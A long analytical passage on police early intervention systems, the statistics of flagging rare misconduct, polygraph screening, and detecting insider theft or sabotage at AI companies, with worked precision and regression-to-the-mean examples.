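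Helsby, Carton and colleagues (2018) report in *Early Intervention Systems* that their system made 75% more correct flags and 20% fewer false positives than the old one. The same team's 2016 paper reported 12% more correct flags and 32% fewer false positives. The team calls the 2018 results preliminary. The difference may come partly from the threshold the team chose for flagging officers, since flagging more people produces more correct flags and more wrong ones. Reports on police reform often repeat the 75% figure, but a percentage improvement on a system close to chance can make the new system sound more accurate than it is.

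Charlotte's broad definition of an adverse event covered sustained complaints; unjustified uses of force, searches, pursuits and shootings; and car accidents and injuries that the department judged preventable. The team excluded some minor matters, such as misuse of sick leave. A prediction could therefore count as correct if the officer had a preventable car accident, just as it would if the officer shot somebody without justification.

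Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which dispatches would go wrong, and found that the situation mattered more than the officer. Without details of the call, such as its type, priority and travel time, the predictions were no better than guesses. Predictions from those details alone were about as good as predictions from all the data. The test was exploratory and used an artificial sample in which one dispatch in ten ended badly, whereas the real figure is about one in 10,000. Still, it suggests that a department might prevent some harm by changing whom it sends to which call, without deciding who is a bad officer.

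The department began using a version of the model in November 2017. It runs every day, and a captain reviews the officers in the top 5%, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* (2024). With about 1,900 officers, that is roughly 95 at a time. The model in the 2016 test flagged nearly a third of the officers, so the version in use should have higher precision but miss more of those who later cause trouble.

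### San Francisco

San Francisco's system flagged an officer for any new shooting or weapon discharge, three uses of force in three months, three complaints in six months, or four complaints in a year. It also flagged anyone with five events in six months or six in a year, counting events of ten listed kinds. *SFPD EIS* (2018), by the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, which also developed the Charlotte model, compares these flags with later rulings by the department. A flag counted as correct if, within the next 12 months, the officer had an incident that the department later ruled sustained, unjustified or preventable.

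Under the version of the program that began in 2016, 61 of 941 alerts were correct, or 6.5%. Many officers received more than one alert. Of the 385 officers flagged, 32 were flagged correctly, or 8%. These figures cover the alerts that remained after a sergeant reviewed the automatic ones and threw out nearly a third. The review did not change the share that were correct.

Supervisors rarely acted on the alerts, so it is unlikely that many correct flags looked wrong because the flagged officers got effective help. Slow investigations are a bigger problem. Cases took about a year to close, and the reviewers had reliable outcomes only up to January 2017, so some later flags they counted as wrong may have proved right.

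The number and accuracy of a system's alerts depend heavily on which events it counts. In January 2016, the department began recording the pointing of a firearm as a use of force, and alerts tripled from about 50 every two months to about 150. Firearm pointing accounted for 76% of the alerts sent to supervisors, and only about 5% of those were correct, compared with 14% of the rest. An AI company could cause a similar surge in false alerts by counting a new kind of log entry toward an existing threshold.

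The center then built a prediction model from San Francisco's records. Of the 266 officers the model ranked as riskiest between January 2015 and January 2017, 55 (21%) had an adverse incident in the following year. Comparing this with the old system's 8% overstates the model's advantage, because the two figures cover different months. In the months for which the center had both sets of alerts, 16% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the old system's. The old system had more correct alerts in total, 57 against 41, because it issued more than twice as many.

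Another reason to expect less from the model in practice is that the center built 1,400 versions, chose two that had performed well on past data, and reported their results on past data. Some of the versions that performed well will have done so by luck. The university also licensed the technology from the Charlotte project to a company it partly owns, as Chicago Booth Review notes, so it has a financial interest in the approach. These concerns don't make the finding wrong, and the model did beat the thresholds in both cities, but an outside test of a running system would be more convincing.

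The review supports a longstanding complaint among San Francisco officers that the system punished hard work. Officers flagged by the thresholds had nearly three times as many arrests as others and five times as many vehicle pursuits. Some officers were proud of their alerts. The model's rankings depended less on activity, and many of the officers it ranked highest were not especially busy. Setting the old system's thresholds from past data instead of by judgment improved it little.

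### Chicago

The largest of these studies, *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), used records for every Chicago officer from 2010 to 2018, between 12,000 and 13,000 people a year. Its models used up to five years of each officer's complaints, use-of-force reports, arrests, attendance and assignments to predict which officers would have misconduct on record in the following two years. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To keep a model from memorizing individual officers, the researchers divided the officers into three groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other two.

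This is a fair test of whether a model works on officers outside its training data, but a weaker test of forecasting. A model scoring an officer for 2012 could have been trained on other officers' records from later years, which a department would not have had in 2012.

They predicted on-duty and off-duty misconduct separately. On-duty misconduct meant a sustained complaint about, for example, excessive force, an improper search or arrest, or verbal abuse. Off-duty misconduct meant any complaint, proven or not, about problems such as domestic incidents, drugs, alcohol or fights.

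| | On-duty | Off-duty |
|---|---|---|
| All officers with misconduct within two years | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Precision, flagging the top 2% | 10.8% | 24.8% |
| Recall, flagging the top 2% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Precision, flagging the top 5% | 8.4% | 18.3% |
| Recall, flagging the top 5% | 22.2% | 19.1% |

Of 100 officers in the top 2% of predicted risk for on-duty misconduct, 11 had a sustained complaint in the next two years. Flagging the top 5% instead caught about twice as many of the officers who would offend, but still missed nearly four in five. Most misconduct comes from the large number of officers whose individual risk is low. These figures count a flag as wrong even if the officer committed a different kind of misconduct from the one the model was predicting. By a broader definition, 30 to 40% of flagged officers had some later misconduct.

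A much simpler method came close to matching the model. Stoddard and colleagues ranked officers by the number of complaints against them in the past two years and flagged the top 5%. This caught 16% of those who went on to on-duty misconduct, compared with 22% for the model. The simple count may be the better choice in a smaller organization. The journalist Kevin Schofield, summarizing the study, says a trained model starts to do better at about 500 officers. An AI company may have several thousand staff but far fewer in its most sensitive jobs, so it might not have enough data to justify a complicated model even if misconduct there were as common as in policing.

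The Chicago study also tested whether the model was simply flagging busy officers. Arrests, stops and assignments explained 41% of the variation in on-duty risk scores. The researchers then made an adjusted list of the officers whose scores most exceeded the risk expected from their job and activity. About 72% of the names stayed the same. Of the officers who appeared only on the original list, 10% later had on-duty misconduct, compared with 6.3% of those who appeared only on the adjusted list.

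Adjusting for the job therefore made the predictions slightly worse, but the original list could still be unfair. If the night officer in the earlier example handles more confrontations, that officer may well receive more sustained complaints without being any less careful, and a model could correctly predict them. Accurate predictions are enough for deciding which shifts need more help, but not for judging an officer, because a risk score does not separate the officer's behavior from the difficulty of the job. For that, the department needs to know how the officer behaves compared with others facing the same situations.

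### Complaints and what they miss

All these studies measure misconduct by what departments recorded, so the real amount is unknown. Some people whom officers mistreat never complain, perhaps because they are afraid or expect nothing to come of it, and some complaints are about officers who did nothing wrong. Worden and colleagues point out that even skillful police work sometimes involves force and draws complaints, so neither force nor complaints are a valid measure of misconduct.

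Counting only sustained complaints removes many baseless ones, but it probably removes some valid ones too. Chicago received an average of 2,915 on-duty complaints a year from 2010 to 2018, and investigators sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90. The other 97% are unlikely to have all been unfounded. Some officers whom the table counts as wrongly flagged may therefore have done what the model predicted without having a complaint sustained. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy describes the extreme case, in which a department never rules against its officers and a model trained on its rulings cannot identify any of them as high-risk.

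Worse, the errors may follow a pattern. If well-connected officers can get complaints dismissed, a model trained on sustained complaints could learn to predict who lacks connections, and it would look accurate when tested against the same biased records. Stoddard and colleagues were able to examine this because investigators in Chicago began sustaining a larger share of complaints around 2016 and 2017, when the city introduced body cameras and overhauled the agency that investigates many complaints. Total complaints and uses of force fell over the same period, so the most likely explanation is that investigators were proving more of the misconduct that occurred.

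The researchers trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones, then had each flag 247 officers in 2017. Only 66 officers were on both lists. About 12% of the officers flagged by the older model later committed on-duty misconduct, compared with 23% for the newer model. The older model still did considerably better than chance, since the rate for the whole department was 2.9%. But training on the older, poorer records halved the number of correct flags, and testing the model only on those records would not have revealed the loss.

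The off-duty model may also be racially biased. When it flagged 2% of all officers, it flagged 3.6% of Black officers and 1.4% of white officers. Roughly a quarter of the flagged officers in each group later had an off-duty complaint, so by that test the model was equally accurate for both. But if people complain more readily about Black officers, that bias would affect both the complaints used to build the model and those used to check it. Investigators sustained off-duty complaints against flagged Black and white officers at nearly the same rate, which is some evidence against such bias but does not rule it out.

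Even unproven complaints help predict misconduct. Using only past complaints, both proven and unproven, a model that flagged 5% of Chicago officers caught 16% of those who later had on-duty misconduct. When the model used only sustained complaints, it caught 8.6%. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems*, a brief for policymakers, describe flags based only on sustained complaints as not much better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, since random flagging would have caught 5%, but leaving out the other complaints did reduce the share caught by almost half. They found that a long series of minor or unproven complaints predicted an officer's future conduct better than a single serious finding did.

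An AI company would face the same choice about whether to keep colleagues' reports that it investigated but could not prove. Keeping them would probably help it rank staff by risk. But an engineer cleared three times could then rank as riskier than one nobody had ever accused, and a few colleagues with a grudge could raise someone's ranking by filing reports.

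## Why theft and sabotage are harder to predict than police misconduct

Most police flags for serious misconduct were wrong, and theft or sabotage at an AI company is much rarer than such misconduct. Roughly 2% of Chicago officers had a sustained on-duty complaint over two years. An AI company would not survive long if the same share of its staff stole model weights or sabotaged training runs in that time.

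### Five harmful insiders among 5,000 staff

Three numbers determine precision:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of the whole workforce that the system flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags wrongly.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, and five of them will steal or sabotage something in the coming year, a base rate of 0.1%. A system with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags four of the five. It also flags 5% of the 4,995 harmless staff, or about 250 people, so its precision is 4 in 254, or 1.6%. The same recall and false positive rate gave 40% precision in the earlier example of 1,000 workers, where the base rate was 4%.

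If the company had one harmful insider instead of five, precision would fall to 0.3%. For half the flags to be right with five harmful insiders, the system would have to catch four of them while flagging only about four harmless people in the whole company, a false positive rate of 0.08%. The Chicago model's false positive rate was about 1.8% when it flagged the top 2% of officers, and it still missed most of the officers who later committed on-duty misconduct.

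### Adding a second check

The company could run a second check on the 254 people. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it flags 80% of the four harmful people and 5% of the 250 harmless ones. That leaves about 3 harmful and 12 harmless people, few enough to investigate properly. Precision rises to about 20%, but the two checks together miss nearly two of the five harmful people.

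The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie detector tests for screening staff, calls this serial testing. Each check multiplies both recall and the false positive rate by a number below one, so both shrink. If a company instead flagged anyone who failed either check, it would catch nearly all five harmful people but also flag about 490 harmless ones.

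Real checks are rarely independent. A divorce can leave an engineer in debt, working late and short-tempered with colleagues, so a credit check, a login monitor and a coworker's report may all flag the same harmless person. If 40% of the 250 harmless people also fail the second check, 100 of them remain under suspicion and precision is about 3%. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods but found no serious studies of combining them to detect deception.

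### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. To show what it could do in security screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought real screening was highly unlikely to be that accurate.

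| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for something rare.

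The same instrument can be useful in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council considered a weaker test, with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of those who are lying. If half the people tested are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty, but if only one in 1,000 is guilty, the figure falls to about 0.4%. Across the cases the reviewers compared, the base rate affected the ratio of wrong to right results more than the test's accuracy or setting did.

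Passing a test can also be harmful if officials treat it as proof of loyalty. Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. The reviewers estimated that if he had taken three such tests over 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before he was caught by one.

They concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. The Department of Energy later cut its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations, but someone who fails is more likely to be a spy only if the smaller group contains a larger share of spies.

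### Too few cases to learn from

Chicago's police records held hundreds of sustained complaints to build a model from. Spying offers far fewer examples. The National Research Council cites a count of 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994. Medical researchers building comparable models typically have at least several hundred cases of each diagnosis.

Known spies are also a skewed sample. Many were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets, and 38% of the spies caught since 1978 were on their first attempt. A model trained on them would mostly learn to recognize spies who were easy to catch.

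*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a US national laboratory report on nuclear facilities, describes training data on insiders as "extremely sparse". Evaluators therefore use substitute measures that may not predict how a system performs in use. Many researchers use invented data instead, most often the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University. In one CERT scenario, described in the review *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), an employee who had never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, then uploads data to WikiLeaks. Real logs would be better, but collecting and labeling them can be prohibitively expensive, according to *Chimera* (2025), which proposes a way to simulate insiders.

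Simulated office workers are more predictable than real ones. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Facade*, a paper on Google's own detection system, that the CERT designers generated harmless activity by random sampling, while real employees do odd things for reasons nobody would think to simulate. A system may therefore raise fewer false alarms on the CERT data than it would in a large company.

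Test sets also tend to contain too high a proportion of harmful activity. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to read security logs. On one version of the CERT data, it had 93% precision, 99% recall and a 2.2% false positive rate. But the researchers followed earlier studies in keeping fewer than 20,000 harmless samples, which made harmful activity far more common than in real logs. If the same recall and false positive rate applied to people at the 5,000-person company, the system would catch all five harmful insiders and flag 110 harmless staff, for a precision of about 4%. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses the system, and Li and colleagues report that it cut manual log analysis by about 90%, but they don't report how many insiders it caught.

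Summary scores can hide a high rate of false alarms. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test built on an invented company, two language models had identical scores on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, but one wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary employees and the other 81.3%. Good results at one employer may not carry over to another. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that an email detector tuned on messages from the energy company Enron scored zero on mail from a different kind of workplace, although it did well after retraining.

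### Harmless researchers and trained agents

In *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a membership group for intelligence agencies and contractors, suggests that employers might monitor changes in login habits, dips in productivity and shifts in the tone of messages. At an AI company, a loyal researcher might stay up all night working on a failing training run, have an offer from a rival lab and talk every week to former classmates in Beijing. *HBEE* (2026), which uses language models to simulate insiders, warns that behavior resembling a threat may instead come from illness, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence.

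Suppose 60% of the five harmful insiders at the 5,000-person company are considering outside job offers, as are 40% of everyone else. Flagging everyone who is considering an offer would catch three harmful insiders along with about 2,000 harmless staff. About 0.15% of the people flagged would be harmful insiders, barely better than the 0.1% expected from picking names at random.

Trained agents cause the opposite problem, because they can avoid showing the signs. If two of the five harmful insiders have learned to look like everybody else, the system flags each of them 5% of the time, the same rate as for a harmless person. It then catches an average of 2.5 of the five instead of four, and the ones it misses are probably those who could do the most damage. The National Research Council had the same worry about the polygraph. In some laboratory conditions, people could beat the test by controlling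 their thoughts or bodies, and a foreign service has a strong incentive to teach its agents how.

A capable insider might also direct suspicion at others. The simulation in *HBEE* suggests that a system that flags whomever colleagues distrust most could disproportionately flag innocent people if the real insider adapts to it. The simulation used software agents in a fictional company, so its result is only a reason to test for the problem in real companies.

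### When a flag is worth having anyway

A flag can be worth having even if it is nearly always wrong. If the review is cheap and considerate, and the possible loss is enormous, looking into 254 people to find four may be a bargain. Let p be precision, s the chance that the response stops a harmful person, H the harm from one theft, and c the cost of the response for each person flagged, including the harm to people wrongly suspected. Acting on the flags pays when:

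p × s × H > c

Suppose a theft would cost $100 million. For each person flagged, the company looks through recent logs and has a short conversation, which costs $2,000 and stops one in four harmful insiders. Reviewing all 254 people flagged costs about $500,000 and prevents one theft on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the company instead suspended all 254 for several months, it would stop half of the harmful insiders, but each suspension would cost $1 million in lost work, resignations and harm to the person suspended. The total cost would be $254 million, which is more than the $200 million in losses that the suspensions would prevent on average.

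If a theft would cost $1 billion, however, even the mass suspension would be worth its cost. A large enough estimate of harm can justify almost any treatment of innocent staff, and that estimate is the least certain number in the comparison. The National Research Council calls the expected harm from an undetected spy the hardest figure to estimate, because some spies achieve nothing and others give away invaluable secrets. The council advised against basing polygraph policy on such a calculation, partly because there is no scientific way to weigh a scientist's morale against a small chance of catching a spy.

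The calculation also has to include the harm to security from losing good people. The National Research Council warned that false accusations could drive away staff whom national security depends on, and an AI company could lose the people who make its models safe. A wrong flag usually does less harm before hiring, when the employer has not yet trained the person. Even then, the council noted, an employer loses more by turning away a nuclear physicist than a baggage screener, and AI researchers are closer to the physicist.

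A review that starts as a minor burden on an employee can also become a serious one. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. In medicine, a doubtful screening result can often be followed by a more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, which is one reason it advised using a failed test only to start an investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. A prediction about an engineer is hard to resolve for a similar reason, because someone who has done nothing wrong can't prove that they never will.

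### Detecting an act

Detecting an act gives the reviewer something to check. If an engineer makes a bulk copy of model weights, the reviewer can look up which file was copied, when and to where, and whether a work order covered it. Thieves are also much more common among people who have just made an unexplained copy than among staff in general. Suppose employees make 300 bulk copies in a year, 290 of which match approved work, and one of the other ten is a theft. Asking about those ten catches the thief and inconveniences nine harmless people, compared with 250 under the prediction system.

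The drawback is that the warning comes late. An alarm raised after someone has taken the weights can help a police investigation but does little to protect the company, so the system has to delay or block the transfer. It can also detect only acts that stand out. An engineer can remember a training method without copying anything, and a malicious change to code may look like ordinary work.

Companies can plant decoys, such as a fake file of credentials that nobody needs for their job, so that opening one stands out. An honest employee may still open one by accident. In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study how many times someone should touch a decoy before the employer treats them as a threat. Waiting for a second or third contact gives more evidence but leaves a thief more time. In the model, waiting often reduces the total harm,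 but acting on the first contact can be better when the damage from a thief is large compared with the harm of a false accusation. The researchers chose the rates at which harmless and malicious people touch decoys, so a company would need to measure its own before using the results.

### Results from real workplaces

Some published results come from real workplaces, but the best tests of insider detection use pretend insiders. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, used two months of logs from about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company. A separate team added invented insiders based on real cases, who accounted for about 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is one user's activity on one day). At the system's best, two or three of the 50 user-days it ranked most suspicious were malicious. That is about 5%,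 or 65 times the rate expected by chance. The system's best score on the measure behind the polygraph's accuracy index was 0.979, well above the 0.90 that the National Research Council considered too generous for lie detectors.

Detecting attacks in general can be much more precise. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and an unusual login may be innocent. But these alerts cover all kinds of attacks, and many outside attackers leave traces, such as malicious software, that an employee using normal access does not.

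Alerts are less reliable where unusual work is routine. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents used inside a company. Of the sessions it sent to human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 49% were false alarms, and 17% were real but harmless, mostly from staff whose job is to test the company's defenses. An AI company's safety evaluators would trigger many alerts of that last kind.

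The most relevant test is Facade, a system Google has used since 2018. It compares the person opening a file with the people who usually open it, and infers what someone works on from their meetings, code reviews and managers. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it on a year of logs that they assumed were almost all harmless, and created suspicious examples by matching one employee's file access with another employee's background. Because the system learns what normal access looks like, it can be trained without real cases of theft, which are scarce.

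Fifteen Google employees volunteered to pose as insider threats for two weeks. They looked for sensitive information outside their usual work, and one of the four scenarios involved AI research, including source code and model weights. A system called Facade ranked staff by how unusual their recent activity was. Auditing the ten highest-ranked people each day would have meant 140 audits over the two weeks and reached three or four of the volunteers, or about one for every 40 audits. The same number of random audits at a company with more than 100,000 employees would almost certainly have found none.

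Kantchelian and colleagues also report a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events. Google records about 10 billion events a year even after removing duplicates, so that rate would produce roughly 80 false alarms a day. They found it impractical to audit single events continuously, so the daily ranking of people matters more. They say Facade uncovered several real malicious events in its first weeks, but they don't give a number.

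The exercise suited Facade because the volunteers were told to look outside their own area. Facade cannot detect misuse that resembles a person's everyday work, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that Google relies on other defenses for that. Google was already running Facade when Linwei Ding spent nearly a year uploading the company's AI secrets. If those files were close to his normal work, Facade would have been unlikely to rank him highly. It would also be unlikely to highly rank a weight custodian who copies the weights they handle every day.

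## What follows a flag, and whether misconduct falls

A flag can prevent misconduct only if someone looks at the record, decides whether anything is wrong, and does something that changes how the person behaves. Police departments close many flags without doing anything, and when they do respond, they usually talk to the officer. In the first studies of these responses, complaints against flagged officers fell by about two-thirds. Chance alone can produce a fall of that size, and studies that allow for chance have mostly found small effects or none.

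### From the flag to the follow-up

In 2014, Worden and colleagues surveyed 243 US law enforcement agencies whose early warning systems dated from 2007 or earlier. In nearly two-thirds of them, someone reviewed a flagged officer's record before the agency decided whether to intervene. Among the agencies with a review, the officer's immediate supervisor conducted it in 42% and internal affairs in 21%.

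The reviewer has to judge whether the events form a pattern. Three uses of force could be three lawful arrests on a busy shift, or three arguments that the officer escalated in the same way. Few reviewers learn to tell the difference. Worden and colleagues visited six agencies and found that training mostly covered the software and the paperwork. None of the people they interviewed had been trained in what patterns to look for. Some supervisors discovered that their department had a system only when studying for the promotion exam.

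If the reviewer sees a problem, agencies choose from a fairly standard set of responses. About 89% of the agencies offer counseling by the immediate supervisor, 84% offer professional counseling, and a similar share offer retraining in department policy. Nearly two-thirds can transfer the officer. These figures don't measure how often agencies use each response.

Outsiders know least about how supervisors carry out the intervention, because their talks with officers are private and some departments require no record of them. *Early Warning Systems*, a 2001 National Institute of Justice report by Samuel Walker, Geoffrey Alpert and Dennis Kenney, warns that a supervisor may simply tell the officer "not to worry about it". The department would count that as an intervention, although the officer may have taken it to mean that the behavior was acceptable.

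About two-thirds of the agencies that Worden and colleagues surveyed keep monitoring the officer afterward, for one month to two years. Baltimore's policy in 2018 called for a stronger response to each new flag. After the first, a supervisor monitored the officer for 30 days and could draw up an improvement plan. After a second flag, the plan was compulsory, and a third involved the officer's whole chain of command.

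### Flags that end in no action

In Denver, a board of managers, supervisors, officers, union officials and one member of the public reviewed flagged officers. An officer was flagged for reaching a threshold such as three complaints or uses of force in three months. Worden and colleagues report that officers reached these thresholds 232 times over nearly three years from 2009. The board took no action in 118 cases. In 84 it informally notified the officer's commander, and in 28 it notified both the officer and the commander and required an informal response. In the remaining two it required a formal plan to correct the officer's behavior.

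The Los Angeles Police Department compares officers with their peers and sends each flag to the officer's supervisor. For a patrol officer, the supervisor's recommendation usually goes through four higher ranks. *Review of the Department's Early Warning System* (2014), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, covers all 748 flags that the department finished processing between November 2012 and February 2013. Supervisors closed 524 of them, or 70%, with no action, and 168 more ended in an informal meeting. In another 32 cases, the department had dealt with the matter before the flag appeared. Only about 3% of flags led to a response that required formal documentation, such as training or a change of duties. If every flag went through five ranks, the department carried out more than 3,700 reviews in four months for about two dozen such responses.

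These figures record what reviewers decided, which may differ from the true rate of false positives. Los Angeles tells supervisors to choose "no action" when they find no pattern that poses a risk, so 70% of its flags were false alarms only if those supervisors judged correctly. Suppose two departments each close 70 of 100 flags. In one, sergeants read the files carefully and find 70 busy officers doing their jobs well. In the other, sergeants spend a minute on each file and miss serious problems in 20 of the 70 officers. Both departments would report the same number. Worden and colleagues label closed cases as false positives when they chart several of their agencies, which assumes that the reviewers were right.

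A department could check its reviewers' decisions by tracking the officers whose flags they closed. If those officers later had far more misconduct than similar officers with no flag, reviewers would probably be missing problems. The department could also give a random sample of closed files to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. In San Francisco, a sergeant's review threw out nearly a third of automatic alerts without raising the share that were correct, so it probably did little to separate real problems from harmless activity. Supervisors can also have motives for closing a flag that are unrelated to the evidence.

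The Office of the Inspector General also examined the flag histories of 40 officers whom Los Angeles fired between July 2011 and June 2013. In the previous five years, 13 had no flags, 17 had one, and ten had between two and six. Together they had 50 flags, or 1.25 each. If the four-month pace of flagging was typical, a force of roughly 10,000 officers would average about 1.1 flags per officer over five years. By that rough estimate, the fired officers had been flagged only slightly more often than the average officer.

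### The first reports of success

Walker, Alpert and Kenney studied three police early warning systems in the 1990s, and their results did much to spread the idea. In Minneapolis, a supervisor held an informal counseling session with each flagged officer, and complaints against those officers fell by 67% in the year afterward. In New Orleans, flagged officers took a class on handling stress and conflict, and complaints fell by 62%. In Miami-Dade, most flagged officers also got an informal talk, and the share of flagged officers with no use-of-force reports rose from 4% before the intervention to 50% afterward.

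The New Orleans program was the most demanding. Each class included a private session about the officer's record. For the next six months, a supervisor had to watch the officer deal with the public and write an evaluation every two weeks. Officers rated the class 7 out of 10 on average. In the one class the researchers observed, officers participated actively when the material concerned practical police work and lost interest when it seemed abstract or moralistic.

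Walker, Alpert and Kenney were cautious about these results. All three departments were raising standards in other ways at the same time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the flags from that of the other reforms. They had no systematic records of good police work, so they couldn't tell whether officers were also doing less of it. They compared flagged officers in Minneapolis and Miami-Dade with unflagged colleagues, but officers with ordinary records are a poor guide to how officers with bad records would have done without a flag.

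Later studies elsewhere reported similar falls. The Council on Criminal Justice cites a 71% drop in complaints among 44 Australian officers and a 73% drop among 526 officers in New Zealand. Counting Minneapolis and New Orleans, complaints fell by 60% to 75% in four programs in three countries. We would also expect similar falls from chance, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### How complaints can fall by 70% when nobody does anything

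Suppose a department has 1,000 equally careful officers, each of whom averages one complaint a year. Complaints arrive at random, so in a given year about 368 officers receive none and about 80 receive three or more. Those 80 receive about 264 complaints in total, an average of 3.3 each. If the department flags them but does nothing else, the next year they average 1.0 complaint each, like everyone else, which is a 70% fall.

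This is regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result tends to be closer to average the next time, because the extreme result was partly luck.

The problem remains when officers differ in how many complaints they tend to receive. Suppose half of the 1,000 officers average 0.5 complaints a year and the other half average 1.5. The same rule flags about 103 officers, 96 of them from the half with more complaints. The system is mostly picking the right people, but the flagged officers' average still falls from 3.4 complaints to 1.4 the next year, or 59%, with no intervention.

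The New Orleans results look much like these examples. Worden and colleagues point out that the analysis covered 27 of the 74 officers who took the class, leaving out those who had quit or been dismissed and those without four years of data. Complaints against the 27 fell from 100 in the two years before the class to 34 in the two years after, or from 3.7 to 1.3 per officer. Officers could be selected for receiving three or more complaints in 24 months. The figures would look much the same if the class had done nothing, though it may still have helped.

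Miami-Dade's figures have a similar weakness. Officers there could be flagged for using force three times in three months, and anyone flagged for that reason must already have had force reports. This is partly why only 4% of flagged officers had no force reports beforehand.

Experience can also make an intervention look effective. Officers make fewer stops and arrests as their careers go on, and they may become better at calming people down, so complaints against them tend to fall anyway. To isolate the effect of an intervention, researchers need to compare flagged officers with others who had similar records and careers but received no intervention. Complaints against the comparison group should also fall as those officers gain experience and any run of bad luck ends.

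### Comparing flagged officers with similar colleagues

A 2013 study by some of the same researchers, which Worden and colleagues summarize, made this comparison at a large police agency in the northeastern United States. The agency had sent 118 flagged officers through a four-day course. The researchers matched each one with an officer of the same sex, race and academy class who had a similar number of past complaints but had not taken the course. Complaints and uses of force fell in both groups, but no more among the officers who took the course. Arrests, including those officers made on their own initiative, fell somewhat more among those who took it. The course may therefore have made them less active without improving their behavior.

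Worden and colleagues then repeated the study in three more agencies for a federally funded report, written in 2018 but not made public until 2025. To avoid embarrassing the agencies, they gave them pseudonyms taken from villages in New York State. They matched each flagged officer with a colleague by past complaints, length of service, sex and race, and followed both from two years before the flag to two years after. In Chester, one of the three agencies, they looked separately at officers whose supervisors reviewed their records but took no further action.

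| Agency and response | Officers in each group | Yearly complaints per flagged officer, before and after | Yearly complaints per matched officer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oriskany, intervention | 19 | 1.6, then 0.7 | 1.1, then 0.5 |
| Potsdam, intervention | 11 | 2.01, then 0.83 | 1.64, then 1.3 |
| Chester, intervention | 19 | 0.95, then 0.51 | 0.52, then 0.48 |
| Chester, review only | 28 | 0.93, then 1.17 | 0.57, then 0.56 |

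In Oriskany, complaints fell by a little over half in both groups, so without the matched officers the intervention would have looked like another success. Potsdam had the most encouraging results, since both complaints and uses of force fell more among flagged officers than among their matches. In Chester, complaints also fell more in the intervention group than among its matches, but uses of force fell slightly less. None of the differences was statistically significant. Worden and colleagues conclude that the interventions had no effect or, in Potsdam, a very small one.

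The groups were too small to support such a firm conclusion. If officers average one complaint a year, a study needs roughly 75 officers in each group, followed for two years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% cut in complaints. With 19 in each group, it could reliably detect only a cut of more than half. The matching was also imperfect, because Chester's flagged officers began with nearly twice as many complaints as their matches. Regression to the mean would therefore make them appear to improve more even if the intervention did nothing. The results are stronger evidence against the dramatic effects reported in earlier studies than against modest ones.

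An intervention may also fail because there is little to fix. Worden and colleagues note that the officers who received help in these agencies were not behaving very badly on average, and that good sergeants may already have dealt with many problems.

James, James and Dotson (2021), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a police department's early intervention system*, tested whether flagged officers did worse work in the first place. They took 500 incident reports from flagged officers and 500 from others, and used the 667 that had enough detail to score how well the officer had handled each encounter. The scorers didn't know which group a report came from. Flagged officers averaged 80.6% and the others 80.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Police reports may leave out an officer's mistakes, so the test could have missed some poor conduct. But if the scores are roughly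 right, the department was offering help to officers who needed it no more than their colleagues did.

### Whether whole departments improve

Studies can also measure whether misconduct falls across a whole department after it starts a system. This avoids the problem of choosing people at their worst moment, because the figures include everybody. It would also capture officers who behave better to avoid a flag. But anything else that changes at the same time can affect the result.

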